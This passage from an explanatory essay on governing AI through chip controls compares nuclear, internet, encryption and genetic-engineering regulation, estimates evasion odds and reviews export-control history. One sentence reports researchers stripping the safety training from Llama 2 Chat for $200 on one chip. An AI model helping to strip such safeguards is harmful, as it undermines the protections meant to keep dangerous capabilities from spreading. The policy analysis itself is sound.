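Supporters reply that AI chips are easy to separate from the computers most people own, so a rule on those chips could leave almost everyone else unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that chips for AI data centres made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and less than 1 per cent of the most advanced ones.

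Astral Codex Ten points out that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs about $40,000, so nobody's laptop contains one. Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would give the chip industry a lot more paperwork. The blog's author guesses that the industry would go from about the 40th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to the 75th, and a chip expert guessed that it would go from the 20th to the 95th. Even the higher guess describes a heavily regulated industry, like medicines, rather than a police state.

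People could in theory get around the rule by linking ordinary devices, but smuggling or renting AI chips is much easier. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on linked devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest training run so far spread over separate locations was only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model's, and it used AI chips.

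This separation may not last. If production of consumer devices looked likely to double, Plan A would consider taxing the devices or having makers redesign the chips so they could not be used to train AI. That would bring ordinary buyers under the rules, as the sceptics predict.

Inspecting AI chips can intrude on users' privacy in a way that inspecting uranium does not, though supporters of chip controls often compare the two. Uranium's main peaceful use is to generate electricity, and inspectors can monitor a power station without monitoring the people who use its electricity. A data centre's customers use its chips directly, for everything from medical research to advertising. A rule about where chips are can leave those customers alone, but enforcing a rule about what the chips compute may reveal their work. Sastry and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend methods that would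 confirm compliance without showing the inspector anything else, though most of these methods still need research.

### RAND's comparison with other technologies

Vermeer, the RAND researcher, rates the four technologies in his study on the characteristics below.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | yes | no | yes | yes |
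| Both civilian and military uses | yes | yes | yes | no |
| High barriers to developing it | yes | falling over time | no | no |
| Physical assets a state can control | yes | yes | no | yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the 1970s, and the internet's "no" for risk refers to its early years.

Vermeer does not assign AI to a category, because its place depends on how the technology develops. If AI is very dangerous and needs scarce equipment, he thinks a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could be a useful model. If it poses little risk, private groups could set standards, as they do for the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to build, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and prefers the approach of genetic engineers. In 1974 they voluntarily paused some experiments, and the following year agreed on safety rules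 at a conference in Asilomar, California.

Training a leading AI model today looks most like the nuclear column, because it takes thousands of scarce chips. Running a copy of an open-weight model looks more like the encryption column. A government may therefore face both situations at once, and a model moves from the first to the second when its developer publishes its weights.

Voluntary rules seem a weak way to control AI that is both dangerous and easy to build. A Chinese scientist created the first gene-edited babies in 2018 despite regulations and widespread warnings from other researchers, and some colleagues who knew about it did not stop him. Vermeer treats this as a failure of governance. He also notes that even many of the signatories ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause in training large AI models.

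Vermeer also draws a lesson from encryption about the need for agreement. Officials and academics cooperated reasonably well at first because they accepted that the government had real security concerns. The controls lost support once businesses needed strong encryption and felt excluded from decisions. AI companies and their customers already have far more to lose than encryption companies did in the 1970s.

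### Copied models and cheaper training

Controlling a trained model is much like controlling encryption software. A rival government would not accept a developer's word that it had deleted a model, and Barnett points out that even a willing developer would have trouble proving it, because training spreads copies over many chips and saves earlier versions along the way.

Users can also change a model after its release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in the original training. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one chip. Testing an open-weight model before release therefore cannot establish what people will be able to do with it.

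For this reason Barnett wants governments to control training, which takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas a few chips can run the finished model. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 every year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years (100,000 ÷ 3^4). At the faster rate, it would take about 28 in two years (100,000 ÷ 60^2). A government could not know from these estimates whether a limit on training would last for one year or several.

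Some dangerous models may never need many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A limit on training compute low enough to cover a harmful biological model of that size would also cover much harmless research.

Sastry and colleagues respond that while any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach, the most capable models keep getting more expensive. A rule on chips would still affect the leading developers after smaller companies had caught up with last year's models. How much this helps depends on what the government fears. If it fears that a rival will get ahead, restricting the rival's chips can help for as long as more computing power makes better models. If it fears a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the rule can only delay that ability's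 spread to many people.

Supporters of controls often accept this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which calls for strict limits on the spread of dangerous AI, says they are not a permanent solution but would give society time to become more resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan also want more resilience, but think controls would provide only a few extra months. The two sides disagree mainly about how much time controls can provide and what drawbacks they would have.

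### How much evasion an AI rule could bear

Chinese censors can tolerate a few per cent of internet users getting around their filter, because most people still see the approved news. A rule against an AI model that could help kill millions of people might fail if one group got around it.

Suppose 20 groups try to build such a model, all would succeed without the rule, and the rule has the same, independent chance of stopping each one. If that chance is 95 per cent, the probability that at least one group succeeds is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). At 99 per cent, the probability is still 18 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 2 per cent. None of the controls in the table came close to stopping 99.9 per cent of attempts. The estimate is pessimistic, because most groups would fail anyway for lack of money or skill, and intelligence agencies would also be looking for them.

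Barnett's proposals show what such a strict rule might require. Governments would ban training runs above a set size, move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. They might also track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan warn about an outcome close to this. They and Barnett largely agree on how intrusive strict control would be, but Barnett thinks the danger could justify it.

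A government that only wanted to slow a rival down would need much less control. It could leave researchers alone and allow smuggling as long as the rival still had too few chips to keep up.

### Which cases people choose

Each side in this debate chooses the history that suits it. Pessimists Archive mostly tells of alarms that now look foolish. Astral Codex Ten compares chip factories to medicine factories, where inspection is so routine that few people see it as a threat to freedom. Controls that work quietly also attract less attention, as when printer makers added yellow tracking dots to pages for years before most customers had heard of them.

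Arms control in general has had more successes. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list several technologies that governments restricted before armies came to depend on them, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. Agreements tend to succeed when the weapon has little military value, few countries have to take part, and they can check on one another. AI's high military value makes an agreement less likely to succeed. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that any agreement could keep AI in general from spreading, although they think limits on hardware could help verify narrower bans. Their examples are weapons, which few civilians would miss if they were banned.

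CoCom was the longest attempt to restrict exports of advanced technology, and people still disagree about whether it succeeded. ChinaTalk concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites the Soviet Union's hard lobbying against the controls as indirect evidence that they worked. The lobbying suggests the controls hurt, but Soviet officials may simply have wanted cheaper and easier trade.

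*Hard Then, Harder Now* is more skeptical. It cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export controls, that the United States led in electronics by two to five years. Mountain said the controls had contributed to this lead, but not how much. The study also argues that Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at adopting and improving foreign technology. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise predicts that chip controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

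Supercomputers are probably the closest precedent for AI chips, because they too were expensive and came from very few makers. Controls on them worked comparatively well until buyers could link desktop computers together instead.
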